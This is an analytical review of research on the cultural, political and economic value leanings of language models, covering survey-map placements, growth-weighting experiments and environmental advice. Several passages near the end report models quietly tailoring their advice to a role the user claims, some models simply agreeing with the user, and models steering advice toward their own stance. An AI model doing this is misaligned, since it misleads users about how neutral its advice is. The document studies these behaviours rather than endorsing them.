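In a 2024 journal article, Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). All five fell on the self-expression side of the map. GPT-4o was at a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models varied much more on the axis from traditional to secular values. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o leaned secular, GPT-4 Turbo leaned traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. The nearest country also changed across versions, from Sweden to New Zealand to the Netherlands to Finland.

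The prompts told the models to answer as "an average human being", "a typical person" or "a world citizen". GPT-4o's answers resembled those of Finns, and most people do not think like Finns, so the answers also misrepresented the typical person. Strictly, a model's default is how it answers when the prompt assigns no viewpoint, so these results measure something slightly different.

In the 2025 cognitive-science paper *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 WVS questions on social values with those of 64 countries and territories. Each of the five parts of WEIRD, taken alone, was associated with closer agreement. When the researchers considered all five together, only "Rich" and "Western" were still associated with it, "Rich" more strongly. East Asia and Russia were also represented fairly well, though the researchers grouped countries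 using answers that the model gave when told which country to speak for. They chose an old model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and gave probabilities too extreme to compare with human answers.

A model that resembled rich countries in general would pose a different problem from one that resembled Western countries. The evidence does not favour wealth alone as the explanation. Taiwan is rich, yet Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's distance from it on the map was 2.40, twelve times its distance from Finland.

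### Newer models, with no country named

Later models show the same lean. Czolgowski and Iyasele summarize a 2025 study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who compared seven models with 64 countries. Agreement was highest with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and lowest with Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated Tao's procedure on five models that anyone can download. When the prompt named no country, all five models landed close together, far towards the self-expression end of the map. Both teams used the same ten questions and the same scale, so the models' average distances from all the countries can be compared directly across the two studies.

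| Model | Average distance from a country | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | Tao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | Eren and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | Eren and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | Eren and colleagues |
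| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | Eren and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | Eren and colleagues |

The figures show no trend towards the rest of the world. But they are a crude measure of bias, because a model could lower its average distance by moving to the middle of the map without representing any country well.

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, also placed GPT-OSS 20B in the secular, self-expression quarter of the map. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026), the same five models answered as people in 234 occupations. Their answers as accountants and security analysts moved towards the Confucian countries, but their answers for most occupations still fell around Protestant Europe and its neighbours.

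Commercial models from 2026 are harder to place. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 101 WVS questions with those of people in 12 countries and French-speaking Canadians. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as possible), the average gap between a model's plain answers in English and people's answers was about 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

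Those gaps look large partly because the study recorded only one reply for each model, question, country and prompt, and one reply can't match a divided public. If a country splits 60/40 between two options, even a reply that picks the more popular one leaves a gap of 0.4.

The study does contain an indirect sign of an English-speaking default. When the prompt named Jordan, Egypt, India or China, the models' answers usually moved much closer to those of people there. When it named Great Britain, Canada or the United States, the match improved little or got worse. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models' default answers were already closer to those of people in these countries.

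### The questions that concern progress

None of the map's ten indicators covers economic growth, the environment or technology. The closest is the question on national aims, which contrasts order and stable prices with free speech and more say in government. A model can therefore be placed near Finland on the map without having answered any questions about growth.

The WVS does have questions that bear on progress more directly, elsewhere in the questionnaire.

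| WVS question | What it asks | Part of a picture of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Q111 | Whether to put the environment first, even if growth slows and some jobs go, or growth and jobs first, even if the environment suffers somewhat | Goal |
| Q152 | Which national aim matters most for the next ten years: "a high level of economic growth", strong defence, more say at work and in communities, or more beautiful cities and countryside | Goal |
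| Q158 | Whether science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable | Means |
| Q159 | Whether they will bring more opportunities for the next generation | Means |
| Q160 | Whether people depend too much on science and too little on faith | Authorities |
| Q163 | Whether the world is better or worse off because of science and technology | Means |

These questions are coarse. Someone who thinks clean technology will allow growth to continue and someone who wants rich economies to shrink could both put the environment first on Q111. None of the six questions is about whether all societies develop along the same path. Other surveys are more detailed. For example, the German survey behind *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) includes a question on whether people must find ways to live well independently of growth.

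Results for single questions are scarce. The clearest comes from Durmus and colleagues, who asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it in surveys. If all the other answers count as one option, the model's similarity score works out at about 0.55 for the United States, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia. The model was closest to the Americans but gave the economy far less weight than they did, so "Western" is a poor description of its answer on this question.

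For 2026 models, the survey studies do not appear to report default answers to the individual questions on the environment, national aims or science. Wedgwood and colleagues report scores for groups of questions. One group, which they call productivist materialism, includes Q111 and Q152 along with questions about work, order and security. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how someone from a named country would answer, its answers in this group moved 0.256 closer to the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer can't move closer by more than its original distance, so the model's default answers must have been at least that far off on average. Q111 was among the questions that improved most across the study. The scores do not show the direction of the error, so we can't tell from them whether these models' default answers give growth more or less priority than people's answers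 do.

### How far to trust the placements

Some of the ten indicators make little sense when the respondent is a computer program. A model has no nationality to be proud of and has signed no petitions. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about the respondent's own happiness and health for this reason, but happiness is one of the map's indicators and counts towards the self-expression axis, as do trust and petition signing. Developers train assistants to be pleasant, which may well lead them to call themselves happy and say that most people can be trusted. This training could explain part of the models' apparent Western lean.

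Small changes to a question's format can also change a model's answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either the option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

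Tao and colleagues checked ten wordings, but they changed only the description of the respondent, for example from "person" to "individual", and did not vary option order or answer format. Slight changes to the question itself can also matter. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) reports that an early Google model, LaMDA, gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

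Forcing a model to choose can create a preference it would not otherwise express. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. Given four options, none of them neutral, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that every time. A question like Q111 also offers two sides, so a strong lean towards the environment might weaken or disappear if the model could answer that the two goals need balancing.

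In free text, models can avoid choosing. When Durmus and colleagues let their model explain its answer to a question about sex outside marriage, it picked "depends on the situation" and added that it makes no moral judgements. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method between fixed-choice questions and free text, turning the map's indicators into scenarios and inferring the model's position from its responses.

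A model's place on the map is also a weak guide to its views on other subjects. Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only a few of six cultural dimensions, then compared these groups with those based on all six. The match was little better than chance, both for people and for models. Answers to a single question can also differ from what a model's place on the map would suggest. When Johnson tested PaLM, another early Google model, its answers about having homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and farthest from those from the Netherlands.

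Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national averages also hide large disagreements within countries. If half of a country puts growth first and half puts the environment first, a model that splits 50/50 between the two answers gets a perfect score, even if no one there holds a mixed view. The map loses more detail because it shows each country as a single point.

These criticisms make it unwise to read much into whether a model is nearest to Finland or New Zealand. They do less to explain why the general lean keeps coming back, since random effects of option order would scatter models across the map. The 2026 map studies count for less as independent support because they copied Tao's questions and much of his team's method. But Durmus, Atari and Qi used other questions and measures and also found closer agreement with rich Western countries, so the lean in direct survey answers is probably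 real. Whether it extends to ideas about progress is still unclear, because so few of the questions concern them.

### The theory built into the map

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a study of how models represent changes in national values, traces the map's indicators to two works by its creators. Inglehart and Wayne Baker published the first in 2000, and Inglehart and Welzel published the second in 2005. Both titles include "modernization," and the second work is subtitled *The Human Development Sequence*.

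Their theory links each axis to a stage of economic change. As societies industrialize, people rely less on religion and traditional authority, and national values move from traditional to secular-rational. As service and knowledge work replace factory work, and people grow up without fear of hunger, they care more about choice, tolerance and having a say. National values then move from survival to self-expression, which in turn helps democracy. A country's position on the map therefore also indicates how far it has gone through changes that the theory expects in other countries too.

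That makes it hard to use the map to test whether models favour one picture of progress, since the map itself contains one. Its label for the values most common in poorer countries is "survival". One reader may see a model near Sweden as Western and another may see it as advanced, and the map can't show which reading is right. The 0.85 correlation with the Human Development Index is ambiguous in the same way. It would appear if people's values change as they get richer, as modernization theory holds, but also if rich countries simply wrote more of the text that models learn from.

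The map barely captures other pictures of progress. None of its ten indicators covers harmony with nature, so a model that had absorbed buen vivir could give the same answers as one that had not. A follower of ubuntu who trusted other people, honoured elders and believed in God would move towards self-expression on one axis and tradition on the other, but the resulting position would not show the ethic that connects those answers.

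There are good arguments for the map. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found similar axes, in different periods and in independent studies. The axes come from how people's answers group together, which a theory can't determine in advance. Inglehart and Baker also argued that religious and historical traditions have lasting effects, so that Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian countries continue to differ even as they grow richer. Their version of modernization theory allows for more variety than Rostow's five stages do.

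Statistics can only group the answers to questions that someone chose to ask, though, and Inglehart and Welzel selected these ten from a much longer questionnaire. Johnson argues more generally that instruments help create what they measure. GlobalOpinionQA partly avoids the problem because it uses thousands of questions and has no axes, but Pew's researchers wrote most of those questions in the United States. A fairer test would add questions from people who hold the other pictures of progress, such as whether a community has made progress if it grows richer while its members drift apart.

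## How much weight models give to economic growth

A survey question such as whether the environment or growth should come first shows which side a model picks, but not how much growth it would give up for a given improvement in air quality. Asking about one goal at a time is even less informative, because a model that calls growth important will usually call jobs, equality and stable prices important too.

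Political scientists use conjoint experiments to get round this problem. The researcher describes a proposal with several features, varies them all, and asks for one overall judgement of each version. The respondent never has to say which feature matters most. Imagine a model that scores four economic forecasts out of 100:

| | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| High growth | 70 | 52 |
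| Low growth | 66 | 48 |

The two high-growth forecasts average 61 and the two low-growth forecasts average 57, so high growth raises the average score by 4 points. The two low-unemployment forecasts average 68 and the two high-unemployment forecasts average 50, so high unemployment lowers it by 18 points. If asked directly, the model might have described both growth and low unemployment as vital.

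### Seven outcomes and five policies

In *Left Leaning Models* (2025), Chupilkin, an economist at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, ran a much larger version. The prompts described five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalization, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each prompt cast the model as the responsible official of "Country X", such as its finance minister, and gave a two-year forecast of the policy's effects. The model scored the policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

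Every forecast covered seven outcomes, each at a high or low level. That makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, or 640 scenarios across the five policies. Chupilkin had GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, score each scenario 100 times, for a total of 64,000 scores. The last column shows the average change in score when an outcome moved from low to high.

| Outcome | High level | Low level | Effect on score |
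|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Higher | Near 5% | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and local pollution increase | They decrease | −14.5 |
| Income inequality | Gini coefficient rises by 2 points | It falls by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial risk | Bank stress becomes more likely | The system stays stable | −12.7 |
| Public debt | 90% of GDP | Below 60% of GDP | −9.0 |
| Inflation | 5% | Near 2% | −7.1 |
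| Growth | 2 percentage points above forecast | 0.5 points above forecast | +2.9 |

Growth had the smallest effect of the seven, accounting for less than 4% of their total of about 76 points. That total is close to the 73-point gap between the model's average scores for the best possible forecast (99.3) and the worst (25.9), so it is reasonable to treat the effects as separate weights that add together.

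The weights also changed with the policy in ways an economist would expect. High inflation subtracted almost 13 points when the model played a central bank governor and between 5 and 6 points otherwise. Debt counted most in the tax reform. High growth added 5.5 points to the regulatory reform and 4.4 to trade liberalization, but had no detectable effect on the interest-rate decision.

Chupilkin then repeated the fiscal-stimulus scenarios on four other models.

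| Outcome at its high level | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −17.5 | −36.1 | −12.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |
| Inequality | −12.5 | −16.3 | −9.2 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
| Environmental harm | −11.5 | −22.6 | −6.8 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| Financial risk | −12.9 | −15.0 | −8.5 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
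| Inflation | −5.9 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| Growth | +2.2 | +6.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |

Unemployment had the largest effect on every model, and growth had the smallest or nearly the smallest. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the growth effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The low weight on growth appeared in models from three companies.

### An exchange rate between growth and equality

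The size of each effect depends partly on how far the experiment moved the outcome. The two growth levels were 1.5 percentage points apart. The two inequality levels were 4 points apart on the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. Dividing each effect by its range puts them on a fairer footing:

- growth: 2.9 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.0 score points per percentage point of growth;
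- inequality: 14.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.6 score points per Gini point.

One Gini point therefore counted about as much as 1.8 percentage points of growth. The table of effects shows an almost five times larger effect for inequality than for growth, but the difference per point is less than twofold.

Even that figure is an average of quite different results. The same calculation gives 1.1 points of growth per Gini point for the regulatory reform, 1.7 for the tax reform and 2.1 for the stimulus. For the stimulus alone, it gives just under 1 for GPT-4o and about 12 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rate is not meaningful where growth had no detectable effect.

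It is hard to say whether a trade-off of 1.8 percentage points of growth against one Gini point is unusual. Both changes are large: rich economies often grow by about 2% a year, so 1.8 points is roughly a normal year's growth, and a country's Gini coefficient seldom moves by a whole point in a year. Chupilkin did not put the scenarios to people, so we can't tell whether voters or finance ministers would have set a different rate.

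### How far the result can be trusted

The most serious weakness is that even the low level of growth was half a point better than the existing forecast, so the model was choosing between a good result and a better one. Inequality and pollution, by contrast, either improved or got worse. A model that reacts strongly to any sign of harm would produce this pattern even if it also reacted strongly to a recession. Adding a forecast in which output shrinks would show whether this explains the result.

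The design also separates growth from much of what makes people want it. Governments pursue growth partly because it creates jobs and makes debts easier to carry, but the forecast fixed unemployment and debt separately. The weight on growth therefore reflected only the value of extra output with no extra jobs. A model could give little weight to that output and still recommend growth whenever someone asks how to reduce unemployment.

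The environmental effect has no exchange rate because the forecasts did not specify how much emissions and pollution would change. The model's answers may have been based on a slight rise or a disastrous one.

GPT-4o mini may also judge amounts poorly. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey that economists had used to measure what American households would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. The models advised a family of four on whether to vote for a clean-up policy that would cost the family between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. At the highest price, GPT-4o mini still recommended a yes vote 87% of the time for a family earning $75,000. That could reflect either a tendency to answer yes or insensitivity to the cost. If GPT-4o mini responds mostly to whether a number is good or bad news rather than to its size, then dividing its effects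 by percentage points makes them look more precise than they are.

Chupilkin required a single number with no explanation, and reasoning can change such numbers a lot. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax worth paying, GPT-4o's answers were 2.3 times as high if it reasoned first, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were 2.8 times as high. Repeating a prompt 100 times also doesn't guarantee that the result will last. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that 30% of GPT-4o's answers to a trolley dilemma supported sacrificing one person to save several, but only 14% did nine days later, with the same prompt and the same version of the model.

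The prompts assigned an official role, so these scores are not quite defaults either. A finance minister should care about growth and debt more than most people, so the role probably makes the low weight on growth more surprising.

However, a model may well have taken "Country X" for a rich country, where many people think further growth matters less. The good inflation figure, 2%, is the target of the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve, and the good debt figure, 60% of GDP, is the European Union's limit. The experiment does not show how much weight models would give growth in a forecast for a poor country such as Malawi.

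### What newer models add

All five models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. Other tests offer partial substitutes.

In Alexander and Kling's test, newer models did respond to price. At $3,000 a year, GPT-5.6 Terra recommended a yes vote 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. But the sums they thought worth paying were still high. For a family earning $75,000, they averaged about four times the human estimates for Claude Sonnet 5 and about six times for GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison is approximate, and a family's budget is not a nation's output. Still, it suggests that some 2026 models continue to put a high price on the environment, which would fit the results of attitude surveys such as *Greener Than Humans?*

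A budgeting exercise from April 2026 shows a similar emphasis on jobs, though it used slightly older models. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave employment about twice its actual share and housing about four times its actual share. They gave pensions 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, although pensions actually take up 40% to 45% of social spending.

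The prompt explains some of this. It mentioned Spain's youth unemployment and housing crisis, and it offered areas such as education and justice that the official spending figures leave out, so every other share had to shrink. But it also mentioned that both populations were ageing, and the models cut pensions by far more than the extra areas required. The exercise had no line for growth, so it can't show whether the models would have accepted less spending in any of these areas in exchange for growth.

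### Beliefs about which policies work

Chupilkin's prompts supplied the forecasts, so the model only had to judge how desirable the predicted outcomes were. A user who asks for policy advice usually supplies no forecast, so the model must also predict what a policy will do. Those predictions may lean one way even if the model's goals do not.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions against published research. It used 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each listed with a cause, an outcome and whether the effect was positive, negative, mixed or absent. Without seeing the results, four language models worked out what effect a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. For example, the market supporter would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring,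 while the supporter of intervention would expect employment not to fall.

The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the intervention side in 507 cases, the market side in 371, and neither in the rest. Two economics professors checked a sample of the sorting and accepted 94% and 98% of it.

Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results. The models were right on 70.3% of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.8% of those that favoured markets. The gap appeared in 17 of the 20 models and averaged 8.5 percentage points for commercial models and 14.2 for open ones. It also varied by subject:

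| Subject | Accuracy gap in favour of intervention-side findings |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 20.2 points |
| Welfare and redistribution | 14.7 points |
| Trade | 1.0 point |

Only 38 findings concerned trade, so that figure is rough. When the researchers matched findings by subject and difficulty, the overall gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5, which suggests that the gap wasn't mainly due to some market-side findings being harder to predict.

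Matching does not rule out the possibility that the accuracy gap reflects the balance of published findings. More of them favour intervention, and a model that has learned this pattern will lean the same way in uncertain cases. Suppose a model correctly predicts 75% of the 507 intervention-side findings and places the other 127 on the market side. For its predictions to split in the same proportions as the findings, it must also place 127 of the 371 market-side findings on the intervention side, so it gets only 66% of them right. This produces a 9-point gap even though the model favours intervention no more than the journals do.

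The real models came close to this. Among predictions that took one side or the other, 59.5% favoured intervention, compared with 57.7% of the findings. The direction of the models' mistakes is therefore a better guide to bias than the accuracy gap. Mistakes towards intervention made up a larger share of all errors than mistakes towards markets, by 2.3 percentage points in commercial models and 7.3 in open ones. This lean is real, but it is mild in the commercial models, which most people use. The journals may also have a slant, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers choose which questions to study and editors choose which results to print.

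The lean also varies with the model's age and training. GPT-4o mini, the main model Chupilkin tested, had one of the widest accuracy gaps, at 17 points. The much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on market-side findings. In two Qwen models, the gap existed before post-training and grew during it, from 9.9 to 20.3 points in the smaller model and from 11.5 to 16.4 in the larger.

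None of this measures how much weight a model gives to growth. Someone can want growth above all and believe that public healthcare produces it, just as planners in several East Asian countries believed that directed credit did. A model that leans slightly toward the view that government intervention works will recommend different policies from one that doesn't, whatever its goal.

### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

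Another way to find weights is to ask a model to choose between two states of the world, over and over. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with hundreds of outcomes, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any habit of picking the first option. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance of choosing A over B is:

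P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the gap between the two values into a probability. Equal values give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's value rises further above the other. When the outcomes vary in quantity, the fitted values also give exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

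The same method could measure how much models value growth, for instance by asking them to choose between a richer country and a more equal one. But the published case studies cover US policies, human lives, the choice between money now and money later, and the AI's own power and future, not growth or national income. The closest is a set of 150 policy proposals for the United States, on which most models clustered on the political left. The left-right comparison used one language model's imitations of American politicians, so it compares the models directly with those imitations and only indirectly with the politicians.

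Forced choices can also exaggerate a model's preferences, as Khan and colleagues found when they tested how models value lives in different countries. A choice between growth and equality would therefore need a "no preference" option.

It is also unclear whether such rankings affect how models behave outside the test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted values correctly predicted 89% to 96% of new choices between policies. They then gave the models writing tasks in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons.

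The rankings therefore do not seem to motivate the models. They could still shape the models' advice, which is what matters to someone asking what a country should aim for. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses "growth" to mean personal growth, not economic growth. It reports that three models favoured "Exploration & Growth" over "Benevolence & Connection", based on 5,728 dilemmas about careers, friendships and relationships from the discussion site Reddit.

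### Whose priorities these are

In the one experiment that measured the weight of growth directly, growth ranked last for the main model and at or near the bottom for the other four. This does not fit well with the simple claim that language models put growth first, and it agrees with Durmus and colleagues' earlier finding that a model rated a strong economy far below democracy. The experiment did not test a loss of growth, however, so the results do not show that models give growth no weight.

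A model can give growth little weight and still have a narrow picture of progress. Chupilkin describes the models' priorities as left of centre, and comparisons with people give this some support. In *Unveiling Biases in AI*, Becchetti and Solferino (2025) asked ChatGPT 16 questions from the European Social Survey, a long-running study of opinion in more than 30 countries. On a scale from 1 (far left) to 11 (far right), ChatGPT placed itself at 4.65. Europeans who shared its views placed themselves 2.84 points further left on average. The difference was largest on the environment, at about 4 points, and close to zero on the size of government.

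The method probably overstates the distance between ChatGPT and most political groups, because it compares ChatGPT's answer with each group's average answer, and averages tend to be moderate. If ChatGPT strongly agrees that people should care for the environment, only the most committed group will have an average close to that, even though many centrists strongly agree too.

American data suggest the same, though only for an older model. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, had GPT-4 answer a Pew questionnaire as an average American. Its answers were closer to those of left-wing Americans than real average Americans' answers were.

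The models' priorities are therefore compatible with those of educated, centre-left people in rich countries, who already have high incomes and worry about inequality and pollution, but the evidence does not show a closer link. Dislike of unemployment, which the models weight most heavily, is not specific to any class or continent. Only Becchetti and Solferino separated people by education, and their results do not show that graduates agree with ChatGPT more often than other people do.

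Like the survey map, Chupilkin's list of outcomes could not capture ubuntu or buen vivir, since all seven outcomes could appear in a finance ministry's briefing. The scores also don't measure how a model advises a country that is still poor, which the development prompts given to four chatbots test more directly. To find out whose priorities the models share, researchers would have to give the same forecasts to people in Malawi, South Korea and Germany and include a recession among the possible outcomes.

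## Environmental advice: stated concern and the remedies proposed

Environmental harm weighed heavily in Chupilkin's policy scores, but a model can lower a forecast's score for pollution without proposing a remedy. A model asked how to save a shrinking forest might suggest a school campaign, a tax, a logging ban, land rights for the people who live there, or an economy that needs less timber. These remedies rest on different assumptions about who causes the damage and how much of society has to change, so a model's choice among them is better evidence of its picture of progress than its level of concern is.

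### Concern about the environment

For *Greener Than Humans?*, Stefanie Kunkel and colleagues gave 31 models from the United States, China, Germany and France 17 statements from a German government survey. A representative sample of 2,552 people had answered the same survey in 2024. Seven statements measure concern, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. The other ten measure understanding, meaning how someone thinks about environmental problems rather than how many facts they know. Each set yields a score from 0 to 10.

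Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both measures, and four scored below it on both. Most of the gaps were modest, with 22 models falling within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about 68% of Germans. The survey's analysts also sort Germans into five types, and the models' answers tended to be closer to the three types who recognize environmental problems than to the two who oppose environmental policy.

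Four of the ten statements on understanding concern growth or the economic system. One is that the industrialized world reached natural limits to growth long ago, and another is that only a fundamental reorganization of the economy and of how people live can solve environmental problems. A model with a near-perfect score has therefore endorsed ideas close to post-growth, which many economists dispute. But the study combines the ten answers, so a model could score above the German average by agreeing with milder statements, such as that everyone bears some responsibility for future generations.

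The models' answers on carbon prices were more moderate. Kunkel and colleagues asked them how many euros it should cost to emit a ton of CO2, and how much that ton costs the economy. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300. Eleven models gave figures of about 100 euros or less, close to the 73.43 euros that was the average 2025 auction price in the European Union's carbon market. Most models estimated the economic cost to be at least as high as the price they recommended.

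These figures warrant caution. The official estimate depends on how heavily the agency discounts harm to people in the future, and models handle large sums badly. When the researchers asked about investment in ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question used billions or trillions. A price below the official damage estimate may also be more than the public would accept. In Alexander and Kling's test, the models' figures for what households should pay for cleaner water were several times what people themselves would pay.

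The researchers also asked the models what the user should do at home, and calculated how the advice would change emissions. Every model's advice would reduce them, by less than one ton to about five tons a year. Models with higher scores for understanding generally recommended larger cuts, so concern and advice mostly matched in this test. But the questions covered only household choices, such as heat pumps, flights, meat and shower heads, so the models had no chance to recommend a carbon tax or a smaller economy.

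Neither the attitude scores nor the household advice showed a clear link to a model's country of origin. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that companies' shared training practices, including the use of AI-written training text, make models more alike. A German benchmark can't show whether those similar attitudes are Western. The prompt was also in German and placed the user in a large German city. In *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues used a broader benchmark, the People's Climate Vote 2024, a survey by the UN Development Programme and Oxford University. They found no significant bias in models' answers towards specific demographic groups, which is weak evidence against a simple Western lean on climate.

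### How roles and users change the answers

Kunkel and colleagues then tested whether three of the models kept their attitudes when the prompt mentioned a job. Some prompts gave the job to the model ("You are the CFO of a large corporation") and others to the user ("I am the CFO of a large corporation"). The other five roles were a sustainability manager, a worker at a justice-focused charity, an economically liberal politician, a start-up founder and a scientist. They plotted concern against understanding and measured how far each role moved a model from its usual point.

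| Model | Average shift, model given the role | Average shift, user claims the role |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These shifts are large, given that all 31 models ordinarily scored between 6 and 10. The charity role made the answers greener, while the liberal politician role made them less green. The CFO and founder roles shifted the scores less, usually downwards.

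Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice shifted more when a user mentioned being a CFO than when the model was asked to play one, even though only the role-play request told it to answer as a CFO. A finance minister and a forest campaigner could therefore get advice from the same model that differs in how green it is, without either of them knowing.

The models adapted their answers to users but did not represent users' views accurately. When a prompt described the views of one of the five German types, the models' answers were, on average, about two points away from that group's real position. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, report a related failure in the United States, where six models portrayed public opinion as less varied than it is.

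Models' own positions can also affect their advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers, and first made each of six models pick a side. When a user asked for an argument, the models argued strongly for either side, with almost no trace of their own position. When the user described a real decision and asked for advice, all six shifted towards the side they had picked, though the size of the shift varied widely. On public policy, some models agreed with the user almost completely, some argued for their own view and others declined to take a side.

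### The remedies chatbots proposed

A chatbot that agrees with a statement about limits to growth may not bring up the idea on its own. The main evidence on what chatbots propose unprompted comes from a study in *Environmental Research Letters* by Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Claude Instant and Claude 2 from Anthropic, all of which have long since been replaced by newer models.

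Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) describes the study's method. The team wrote 14 prompts about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and solutions of an environmental problem. Three researchers separately put them to each of four chatbots for nine problems: climate change, biodiversity loss, deforestation, air pollution, water scarcity, ocean acidification, soil erosion, fisheries decline and marine plastic. This produced 1,512 responses. The researchers coded the responses against a list of biases drawn from earlier studies and counted how often particular words appeared.

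The chatbots mostly proposed gradual remedies. Van der Ven was surprised by how often they recommended public awareness and education, which he regards as ineffective. In his summary for UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, he adds that they favoured wider use of sustainable technology and avoided mentioning an end to colonialism or to endless economic growth. The phrase "environmental justice" was missing from nearly all the responses.

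The team asked each chatbot who causes each problem, who is most responsible for it, and whether it could give specific names. The chatbots mentioned governments most often and gave businesses some of the blame, but overlooked investors and finance. Their solutions also relied on governments and public policy. They often described Indigenous peoples as vulnerable to environmental damage but made little use of Indigenous or local knowledge about it. Most of the evidence they offered was quantitative work by scientists in industrialized countries, and the newer chatbots were no better than the older ones.

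The findings concern two of the five parts of a picture of progress, means and authorities. For means, the chatbots relied on information campaigns, technology and regulation, and for authorities, they relied on Western science. An article on sustainability policy, *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability*, argues that AI systems can turn disputes about justice and responsibility into technical optimization problems, and cites van der Ven's results in support.

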